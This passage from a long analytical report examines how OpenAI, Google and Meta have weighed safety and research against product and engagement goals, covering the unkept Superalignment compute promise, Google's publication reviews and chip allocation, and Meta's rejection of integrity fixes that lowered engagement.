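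Only 25 employees did not sign, and OpenAI had several safety teams besides Superalignment, so some safety researchers probably signed too, and the dispute did not simply divide product staff from safety staff. But the outcome hurt Superalignment. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal, and he never returned to work. According to Kahn's sources, he had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. After November, Leike had to seek chips from executives who reported to Altman, whom Sutskever had tried to remove. Superalignment now had little to offer the people whose agreement it needed, unlike the safety group in the 100-unit example.

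### The end of the team

Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned a few days later. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes posts in which Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled for compute.

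Leike's complaint was milder than what Kahn's sources alleged. He wrote that the team was "sometimes" short of compute and gave no figure. He had reason to blame OpenAI for the team's difficulties, and he joined its competitor Anthropic later that month, but he had led the team and knew what it had asked for. Ten months after making the promise, OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups.

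William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years, supported Leike's account. Saunders (2024) told a US Senate subcommittee in written testimony that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful". He had also resigned, and was asking Congress to regulate the industry. His testimony adds a named witness, but not necessarily an independent one, because he or Leike may have been among Kahn's anonymous sources.

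### Whose compute was it?

In July 2024, five senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman a letter (U.S. Senate, 2024) asking whether OpenAI would honour its commitment and, if not, what share of its compute went to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise of 20 percent of its compute for safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman added in a post reproduced by NDTV that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company".

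Altman was right that OpenAI had not reserved all the compute for one team, since the announcement had mentioned contributions from many teams. But Sutskever and Leike had promised it for aligning superintelligence. They had also written that the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models, including misuse, bias and disinformation. If OpenAI counts that existing work towards the 20 percent, it can meet the target by relabelling compute it was already using. For example, training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests could count as safety work, but it does little to control a system smarter than its makers.

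Altman's version also left out the words "secured to date". Read literally, it was a promise of a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, which at the end of 2025 would have been about 350,000 H100-equivalents instead of 20,600. He presented his post as a restatement of the 2023 promise, so he probably did not mean to make it 17 times larger.

According to Tech Brew's summary of The New Yorker's investigation, Superalignment got only around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. This figure covers only the team's share, not that of all safety work, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI kept the promise as Altman interpreted it. The summary also doesn't give the date of the total used to calculate the percentage. One to two percent of OpenAI's compute was about 1,000 to 2,100 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and about 3,900 to 7,700 at the end of 2024. Even the highest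 of these is well under half of 20,600.

However, the third schedule in the table would require a share of 1 to 2 percent in the first year. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had not broken the literal promise, and it has until July 2027 to supply the rest to other teams. There is no public evidence that OpenAI adopted such a schedule, and it closed the team long before the large final share would have been due.

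### Why the team went short

A shortage of chips may explain why executives had to refuse somebody, since a fifth of OpenAI's stock was a lot to give up in late 2023. It doesn't explain why they refused a team working on a problem to which they had publicly promised a share. OpenAI's stock of chips also nearly quadrupled during 2024. Much of that growth may have come after the team closed in May, but if executives expected it, they could have told the team when it would get its share.

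The team's proposals may have been weak, or too small to need so much compute. 20,600 H100-equivalents divided among 25 people come to 824 each, while OpenAI as a whole had about 134 for each of its 770 employees. A team that small would have struggled to use its full share at once, so a careful manager might have released it gradually. But gradual release does not explain the refusals, because the team was asking for more than it had while its total remained far below the promise. McGrew and Murati have not publicly criticised the quality of its requests either. To test whether the proposals were the problem, an outsider would need the reasons for each refusal and the refusal rate for other research groups.

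There is better evidence that OpenAI's leaders preferred a different kind of safety research. After Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman wrote that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models in development and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe. That preference would explain both the refused requests and the decision to disband the team. It also fits Leike's statement that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time. If priorities did change, OpenAI never announced that it was withdrawing the promise, and it told the senators that it was still committed to it.

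Some critics suspect that OpenAI never meant to keep its promise. One source's claim that the shortage began immediately gives this some support, and the New Yorker reported that one of Sutskever's memos accused Altman of "lying". But that accusation was about Altman's conduct in general, and Sutskever made it while in conflict with him. Sutskever and Leike had written the promise themselves and wanted the compute. No public document shows whether the executives who approved it were insincere or agreed to an attractive number without working out what it would require.

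The available evidence suggests that a difference over priorities explains OpenAI's failure to keep the promise better than the alternatives do. A shortage of compute made the promise hard to keep, and Sutskever's loss of power removed the person most able to insist on it. Bad faith is possible, but the failure can be explained without it, because nobody who controlled the budget had personally committed to carrying out the promise.

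### Safety teams after Superalignment

OpenAI moved Superalignment's researchers into its wider research organisation. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (The Information), Holmes was open to the change but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers who work beside the people training the next model may find it easier to get a safety method into the training run, but harder to resist when a manager wants them to work on something else.

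In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the economically valuable work people do. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left the company. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team it had created in September 2024 to promote the company's mission, and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. That month, Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company.

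By April 2026 OpenAI had closed most of its safety teams, according to Tech Brew. When the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a comparable disaster, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

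A company that closes a safety team and spreads its researchers across other groups may continue the work and may even spend more on it. But a separate team has a leader who asks for compute and knows when executives refuse. Superalignment's shortfall became public because its members could compare their budget with the promised 20%. That comparison is much harder to make when the same researchers draw on the budgets of several other groups.

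## Google: which research may be published, and who decides

Google's researchers need the company's permission to publish. The company reviews their papers before they go to a conference or journal, and it can ask researchers to change or withdraw them. This matters to researchers because papers build their reputation outside the company. It also matters to outsiders, who may first learn of a fault in a company's products from a paper by its own staff.

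Freedom to publish helped draw researchers to Google, and the company has had two public disputes over restricting that freedom, in 2020 and 2025. Each time, managers had reasons for holding papers back. They may have applied the same standard to every paper, applied it only to papers they disliked, or come up with it after deciding to hold a paper back. To tell which, an outsider needs to know how Google treated similar papers and when it adopted the standard.

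### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and other members of Google's AI ethics team wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models. According to Fortune (2020), it highlighted racial bias in these models, one of which already powered parts of Google's search results. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper after she had submitted it to a conference.

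Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, explained the request in an email to staff. He wrote that reviewers had found the paper below Google's standard for publication because it "ignored too much relevant research". For example, it discussed the environmental impact of large models but left out later work on making them more efficient. Dean also said that the authors had given reviewers one day, although Google required two weeks.

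Gebru called the review opaque and irregular. Google Walkout for Real Change, a group of employee activists, disputed the two-week rule in a letter described in Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*. The group wrote that Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on October 7 and that Google approved it the next day. It also cited internal data showing that most approvals came right before a deadline and 41 percent came after the deadline.

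The two sides therefore agree that the first review took about a day. In an email quoted in a discussion of *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, Dean acknowledged that the paper "was approved for submission and submitted", without naming who approved it. The two sides disagree about whether such haste was unusual. If the activists' figures are right, it was common, and many authors presumably did worse, submitting papers before anyone had approved them. But those figures come from people who were campaigning for Gebru.

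Accounts of Gebru's departure also differ. Dean said she had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions. According to AIWI, an organisation for AI whistleblowers, one condition was that Google name the people who had given feedback on the paper. Google refused and said it accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had not resigned. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that she had asked to negotiate a last day after her holiday, and that Google cut off her email account before she returned.

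### The "sensitive topics" review

Google had also added a second layer of review that year. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) made it public three weeks after Gebru left. Employees said the standard review looked for problems such as leaked trade secrets. Under the new review, Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up certain subjects. A reprint, Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), lists many of these subjects, including the oil industry, China, religion, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services.

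According to a page for research staff, "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Three employees told reporters Dave and Dastin that the policy began in June.

In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems, which services like YouTube use, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The draft of their paper that Reuters saw had raised concerns that these systems could spread disinformation and increase political polarisation. The manager added that the researchers did not need to hide from the real challenges. A request about tone is hard to apply evenly, because two managers could easily disagree about whether a paper is positive enough.

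Google therefore had a written rule about reputational risk several months before the dispute with Gebru, but Dean did not cite it when he objected to her paper. He said that the paper was submitted on short notice and omitted relevant research. It isn't clear whether Google put the paper through the sensitive topics review. If executives were mainly worried about criticism of a technology used in search, they did not give their main reason.

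There is little evidence that Google applied its stated criteria evenly. The approval data, if accurate, suggest that it enforced the two-week rule selectively. The objection about missing literature is harder to classify. The paper's survey of earlier work may have been weak, and senior reviewers may have caught what the first reviewer missed. But Google raised the objection after approving the paper, and conference referees normally judge whether a paper covers the literature. Google could have applied an existing quality standard selectively, or chosen the standard after deciding that it didn't want the paper published. Records of other papers it withdrew for the same reason would help show which happened.

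Google later fired Mitchell too and eventually restructured its responsible AI department, according to Tech Brew's *How Google's 2021 AI ethics debate foreshadowed the future* (2023). Those steps changed who studied the harms of Google's technology, but did not settle what a critical paper had to do to be approved. Departments tend to favour criteria they score well on, and a team hired to find faults in Google's products could not expect to score well on positive tone.

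### One lab instead of two

At the time of the dispute, Google's two main AI labs were Google Brain, which began inside the company, and DeepMind, a London start-up that Google bought in 2014. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking more independence from Google. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which quotes the Wall Street Journal, describes one of their ideas, a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. The founders reasoned that no single company should control powerful AI.

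In April 2021 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, told staff that the negotiations with Google were over. The founders had wanted people outside Google's chain of command to have a say over the technology. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. DeepMind was in a weak bargaining position because Google already owned it.

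Google merged DeepMind and Google Brain in 2023 to catch up with OpenAI after the launch of ChatGPT. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026), DeepMind had been run from the top down, while Brain's researchers had pursued passion projects with little supervision. In October 2024 Google also moved the team behind its Gemini chatbot app into the merged lab, Google DeepMind, so researchers who wrote about how the lab's language models worked or failed were now also writing about their colleagues' product.

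### Tighter rules in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Seven current and former research scientists described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy, according to Ars Technica's republication of the story, *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025). The rules imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI and required several approvals, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

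Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share papers that competitors could exploit and papers that made Gemini look worse than other models. The lab told the Financial Times that it remained committed to advancing research and that the changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

Google had good commercial reasons to delay papers that could help competitors. In 2017 its researchers published the Transformer, the design OpenAI and others later used to build their language models. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." Managers can judge any paper by whether it would help a competitor, and a six-month delay is much milder than a ban.

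Holding back papers because they make Gemini look bad does more damage to the published record. Suppose two teams use the same method to compare Gemini with another model, one on mathematics and one on coding, and Gemini does better only on mathematics. If Google publishes the mathematics result and withholds the coding result, readers will overestimate Gemini even though every number they see is correct.

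Self-promotion may not fully explain which research DeepMind withholds. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A lab interested only in making Gemini look good would have published that work, so managers must have had another concern, perhaps that OpenAI would respond by publishing research on Gemini's weaknesses.

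It is less likely than in 2020 that managers invented the criteria after the fact, because the embargo and the extra approvals were general policies, at least for papers submitted after the rules took effect. DeepMind may also have applied the commercial test evenly. The accounts of unflattering papers suggest selective treatment, but they come from a few former employees, and nobody outside the company has the numbers to check them. A record of every submitted paper, what it found about Gemini and how long approval took would help.

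The publication rules may have led some researchers to leave DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported that a quarter of those who left in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to Zeki, which tracks where AI researchers go. Zeki's researchers thought the rules might have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. But the departures coincided with large offers from competitors and a shortage of chips, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed.

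### Dividing the chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). DeepMind uses them for research and training, consumer businesses such as search run AI features on them, and Google Cloud rents them to other companies.

Before the merger, Brain divided some of its chips through an internal market. Two former employees told the Los Angeles Times that researchers received credits and spent them at prices that rose and fell with demand. One of them, Anna Goldie, said colleagues pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Nobody had to rank the projects, because a group that believed in an idea could save up for it. This suited a period when a meaningful experiment needed few chips, but training a model like Gemini takes far more than a few colleagues could pool.

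Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, now sets the broad priorities. He told the Big Technology podcast that Google first makes sure DeepMind has the compute to stay at the frontier, and that the cloud business is "foregoing short-term revenues" as a result, according to Mint's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says company is giving up short-term cloud revenue*. He did not say how much. Cloud revenue still rose 82 percent in a year, to $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Outlook India's *Google Cloud Is "Forgoing" Revenue For AI Research, Says Sundar Pichai*. But in March 2026 Google refused to sell Meta all the Gemini capacity it wanted, as The Indian Express reported in *Google caps Meta's use of Gemini AI models*.

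Researchers say they are short of chips too. This can be consistent with Pichai's claim, because he was talking about DeepMind as a whole and they were talking about their own projects. Andrew Dai, a former DeepMind researcher, said individual researchers still have a pool of compute, but it shrinks when the lab trains a large model. In 2024, one large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work.

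Dai also said that researchers who want more chips choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini. If he is right, the main criterion leads researchers to drop many projects before proposing them to managers, so a list of approved projects would make the process look more generous than it is. Dai and Goldie both left to start companies and benefit from describing Google as a hard place to get chips. Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" that balances customers' needs with long-term research.

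Some compute allocations depend on who is asking. Goldie said that DeepMind offered her more compute when she was about to leave. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder with no executive title, sometimes overrides the formal process and moves compute to projects he thinks are important (*The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, carried by Hindustan Times).

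But seniority did not guarantee researchers the compute they wanted. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneer of language models who became a co-lead of Gemini. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards left for OpenAI. Even Hassabis, who ran the lab, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research.

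Concentrating on Gemini did not ensure that the right parts of it got resources. Two people told Reuters, for *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, that limited compute and disagreements among the model's many project leaders had left too few resources for areas such as coding. Even when they favoured work that helped the product, Google's managers also had to guess which product would matter a year later. An engineer told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that Google had been preoccupied with protecting search and beating OpenAI at chat.

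### The 2026 reshuffle and the safety councils

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control and became DeepMind's chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over and reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions. Senior leaders in the cloud division expected his appointment to ease their disputes with DeepMind over TPUs, one source said. He had long been the lab's main contact for those leaders.

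Dean left at the same time to start a company. In 2020 he had defended the decision to block a paper, but by 2026 some staff under him and other departing leaders had unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google did not immediately explain what would happen to those teams. Engineers told Nolan that DeepMind was losing independence and that power was moving from London to California. Google denied that power was shifting and said the lab would keep its research autonomy.

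DeepMind has two internal bodies that could resist commercial pressure on safety grounds. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's published AI Principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of artificial general intelligence and recommends safety measures. Both councils depend on executives to act on their findings, and the Responsibility and Safety Council also depends on what the principles contain.

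Google changed those principles in February 2025, when it removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had adopted the pledge in 2018 after employees protested against a defence contract. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. By then, a reviewer who objected to military uses could no longer cite the pledge. Because the two decisions were 14 months apart, it is hard to show that Google dropped the pledge with the Pentagon agreement in mind.

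Alex Turner, a researcher on DeepMind's safety team, tried to influence the deal before Google signed it. Turner (2026) writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and Turner says nothing came of it. He resigned over the deal and warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. His account suggests that a safety researcher could reach the head of the lab without getting a decision.

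Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu also told staff in August that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Reports of the meeting did not name the teams or mention either council, so it isn't known whether the people who support the councils' reviews moved, or whether Kavukcuoglu can overrule the councils' recommendations.

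## Meta: safety fixes judged by engagement, research judged by products

Google's managers could ask researchers for a more positive tone without defining one. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, had a more exact test for changes to its main product. Staff tried a proposed change on a sample of users and checked how it affected a few numbers that every team knew. The integrity teams, which worked to reduce misinformation, hate and other harmful content, faced the same test, and it often counted against them.

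These teams dealt with posts on a social network, not with advanced AI models. But outsiders know far more about their proposals than about those of most AI safety teams, because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed a large set of internal documents in 2021.

### Points for comments

In late 2017, people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than before. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that in December the company quickly drew up a plan to rank posts by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). The ranking would determine what people saw in the News Feed, the scroll of posts on Facebook's main page.

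*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) listed the points in the formula. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. These values did not distinguish angry comments from friendly ones. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before that adjustment, a holiday photo with 100 likes would score 100. An insult aimed at a politician would score 200 if it drew ten angry emojis and five significant comments, even though far fewer people responded.

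When Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced the change in January 2018, he said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. According to internal memos, the company also had a commercial motive, the fear that people would eventually stop using the site. In tests that August, the change had partly met both aims. Time spent had fallen, but comments were declining more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved.

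Publishers soon noticed which kinds of posts earned points. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his company's most divisive posts spread widely while its articles on self-care did poorly. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, so he had reason to object to any change that reduced it. But Facebook's own researchers heard similar complaints from political parties in several countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from 50 to 80 percent of what it posted because of the new ranking.

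### One fix, from test to decision

Data scientists on the integrity team traced part of the problem to a component called "downstream MSI". When Facebook ranked a post for a user, this component predicted whether people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it, and the post moved up if they probably would. A false story could appear near the top of someone's feed because strangers further down the chain were likely to argue about it.

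In early tests, reducing this component for posts about civic affairs and health reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020, and the integrity team wanted to extend it to other subjects.

Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal test plan, gives a practical reason for extending the fix beyond civic posts. In many countries at risk of violence, the software that identified those posts missed a lot of them. The team planned to remove the component for all posts for a small share of users in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. Other users would get one of two limits on resharing or no change. After a month, the team would compare the groups on inflammatory content, misinformation and "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". A session is counted each time a user opens Facebook.

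Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, took the wider proposal to Zuckerberg. In an April 2020 memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, she told colleagues that he did not think they "could go broad". He was open to testing the idea, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Brian Boland, a former Facebook vice-president and now a critic of the company, told CBS News that Zuckerberg "chose to stick with the growth side of the business".

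Facebook therefore kept the reduction for civic and health posts, and in a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, but did not extend it further. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits. The integrity team had made a similar case almost a year and a half earlier.

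Hagey and Horwitz don't report how much false content the wider change would have removed or how much it would have lowered MSI. Without both figures, we can't judge whether Zuckerberg struck a reasonable balance. But under the condition in Stepanov's memo, a material loss of MSI was enough to reject the change, however much false content it would have removed.

### What the threshold left out

Suppose one fix removes 40 percent of the views of false posts and lowers MSI by 2 percent, while another removes 4 percent and leaves MSI unchanged. If managers reject any fix that lowers MSI by more than 1 percent, they will launch the weaker one. They would do the same if the stronger fix removed 90 percent, because their rule is based only on MSI. They could instead score both effects, but the ranking would then depend on the weight they gave each.

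*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports a similar case from late 2020. Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and trained an algorithm to predict which ones they would call bad. Moving those posts down the feed reduced the objectionable content people saw, but people also opened Facebook less often. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more bad posts in the feed but did not reduce how often people opened Facebook, and Facebook approved it.

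Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company never changed the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and the newspaper's sources had no authority over decisions. But the team wrote in its summary that the first results were good except for the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". By that account, the engineers weakened their proposal before any executive had to refuse it. Andrew Dai described something similar at Google, where researchers drop long-term questions because they expect to get few chips for them.

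An engagement test can also be wrong about how much a fix will reduce engagement. In 2017 Facebook began counting every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes, and in 2018 it cut this to four. By 2019 its data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and abuse, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Staff proposed cutting the weight that year, but the company held back at the last minute. One employee attributed this to caution about treating some emotions differently from others. When Facebook set the weight to zero in September 2020, people saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on the site did not change.

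Even an approved fix could fail because post scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred points, but a few scored as much as a billion. Facebook often demoted a bad post by halving its score, and half a billion points was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

Engagement does not explain every refusal. In the same month as Stepanov's memo, and probably at the same meeting, integrity staff showed Zuckerberg a plan to demote pages that built an audience by copying posts that had already gone viral. According to Time, such pages received 19 percent of all page views but 64 percent of the views of misinformation on pages. The staff told him that demoting these pages would not reduce logins or likes. After hearing his feedback, they dropped the plan in favour of projects with a "clearer integrity impact", and he approved several of their other ideas. Andy Stone,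 a spokesman, said that researchers did pursue the plan and initially found no significant effect. If he is right, this was an ordinary decision to back stronger projects.

A proposal that passed the engagement test could still be blocked over political objections, which no metric measured. According to an internal Facebook document on political influence, public policy staff usually reviewed significant changes to the algorithms. The Wall Street Journal (2020) reported that Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, had a central role in vetting such changes and that he called efforts to make conversation more civil "paternalistic". Two people told Roose and colleagues that policy executives had vetoed a tool for notifying users who had interacted with false news, because it would mostly have notified people who shared right-wing stories. Guy Rosen, who ran the integrity division, denied this and said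 the tool had not worked as well as hoped.

### Meta's reply

Nick Clegg, then vice-president of global affairs, answered the Journal's articles in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021). He said the claim that Facebook ignored inconvenient research was "just plain false", and accused the newspaper of selectively quoting leaked material. He argued that some ideas researchers raise are worth pursuing, while others have trade-offs worse than the problem they would fix.

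Clegg had a point about selection, because Haugen and the journalists chose what to disclose and publish. The documents therefore cannot show what share of integrity proposals Facebook turned down. Meta could show this by listing every proposal, with its test results, its drawbacks and whether it shipped. Clegg's reply contains no such list and does not discuss downstream MSI.

Zuckerberg gave his own example in a note to staff, which GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More* (2021) reprinted. He wrote that Facebook had introduced MSI knowing that people would spend less time on the site. That was true, but the company accepted less time on the site to revive comments and keep people coming back, which it considered more important to its future. The example shows that Facebook would trade one measure of engagement for another, not that it would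 accept lower engagement overall in return for less harm.

The emergency measures around the 2020 election are better evidence in Meta's favor. In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff, Facebook describes limiting live videos that its software flagged as possibly related to the election, and admits that this also held back a lot of ordinary content. Facebook later lifted most of the measures but permanently stopped recommending civic and political groups. It was willing to accept such drawbacks for safety in a crisis, when executives could plainly see the danger and expect the drawbacks to be temporary.

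The rejected fixes might also have done less good than their supporters hoped. One study of the 2020 election listed by Tech Policy Press found that reshares amplified political news without detectably changing people's beliefs or opinions. This weakens the case that Facebook's ranking made Americans more extreme, but it provides little evidence about whether false rumours can lead to violence in a country already close to it, which was the concern behind the experiment in at-risk countries.

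Meta has since abandoned some of the changes its integrity teams had won. In January 2025, as it ended its US fact-checking partnerships, it told the teams that ranked content to stop penalising misinformation, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*.

### Testimony from the 2026 trials

Lawsuits over harm to teenagers have produced newer evidence. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The penalty was $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal. Its lawyer had told the jurors that the company invests in safety because it is right and "because it is good for business", according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube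 negligent in the design of their platforms, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence*. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported that Meta agreed in August to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states.

That settlement ended the trial before the jury could reach a verdict, but some of the testimony concerned the same problem as the MSI documents. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, said the company had forbidden his team to make safety settings the default for teenagers because it feared teenagers would spend less time on the app. According to the Los Angeles Times' *What Meta's $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media* (2026), reducing that time was the project's stated goal. If so, Meta blocked the change because it expected the change to achieve what the project was meant to do.

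Other evidence suggested that Meta undercounted harm even when it tried to measure it. Arturo Béjar, a former engineer testifying for the states, said executives relied on "prevalence", which covers only content that breaks Meta's rules. His team had found 100 to 400 times as much harm as that figure captured. In a 2023 chat, Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, complained that lawyers had removed statistics about teenagers' exposure to suicide and eating-disorder content from a presentation to executives. He thought the numbers could "change the outcome of the discussion". Executives would have needed them to weigh safety against engagement. Meta maintains that it took steps to protect young users.

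### FAIR and the product groups

For years, Meta didn't ask most of its AI researchers to improve a product. The company founded its Fundamental AI Research lab, FAIR, in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and let it publish widely and choose long-term questions.

This changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023 Zuckerberg set up a separate generative AI group to put the technology into Meta's apps. FAIR had built Meta's first Llama language model, but the product group took over later versions. Fortune (2025) describes the 2023 and 2024 models as highly successful and Llama 4, released in April 2025, as a flop. Critics thought Meta had rushed it out and perhaps inflated its test scores. Meta had also been losing senior researchers for a year.

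Zuckerberg responded by starting again with new people. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and recruited its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on superintelligence (O'Brien, 2025). Wang took charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which combined FAIR and the product teams with a new unit, TBD Lab. TBD Lab had about 100 handpicked researchers and unusual autonomy, according to Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026). *Meta's new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company* (Tan, 2025) cites two people who said the unit worked beside Zuckerberg's office because he wanted to keep it away from the company's bureaucracy.

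In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI organisation. FAIR, the product teams and the infrastructure group all lost people, while TBD Lab lost none and kept hiring. In a memo that Axios reported, Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. That reason was consistent with sparing TBD Lab, which was already small, but it didn't concern the value of anyone's research, and Wang was defending cuts that spared a unit he had handpicked. A simpler explanation is that TBD Lab was building the model on which Zuckerberg had staked the company's recovery.

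LeCun announced the following month that he was leaving to start a company. He considered large language models a dead end and wanted to build other kinds of AI, according to Futurism. He may have been wrong, and Meta had good reason to put most of its money into the approach that was working for its competitors. But a lab that judges researchers by what they contribute to its next language model cannot give much credit to work meant to replace language models, however good that work is. Jerry Tworek left OpenAI two months later over a similar disagreement.

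### Serve the apps or catch up first?

Meta's leaders also disagreed about what the new model was for. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wanted Wang's team to train it on Instagram and Facebook data so that it would improve the company's feeds and advertising. Wang argued that Meta should catch up with OpenAI and Google before thinking about products. These accounts come from unnamed sources in a New York Times report that Sherwood News summarised.

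Each side favoured a criterion that suited its own group. Cox could judge a model by its effect on the apps he ran, while Wang had been hired to catch up with rivals and would succeed if his model matched theirs. Money was also at stake. Benzinga reported that, according to the sources, Meta had proposed moving nearly $2 billion to Wang's team from Reality Labs, Bosworth's virtual-reality division. Meta denied any internal conflict and said the next year's budget was not final.

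Wang's team released a competitive model first, and the products followed quickly. Muse Spark came out in April 2026, and Ars Technica called it Meta's most credible AI model yet. Fortune (2026) reported that by July it was running Meta's AI assistant, and Superintelligence Labs had added models for images and video. Meta also expects Muse models to improve its advertising and how it chooses content for users, so Cox and Bosworth may get much of what they wanted. Some of the burden fell on engineers pulled into an Applied AI unit, which Zuckerberg had created in March, to help collect data. Some of them found the work mind-numbing.

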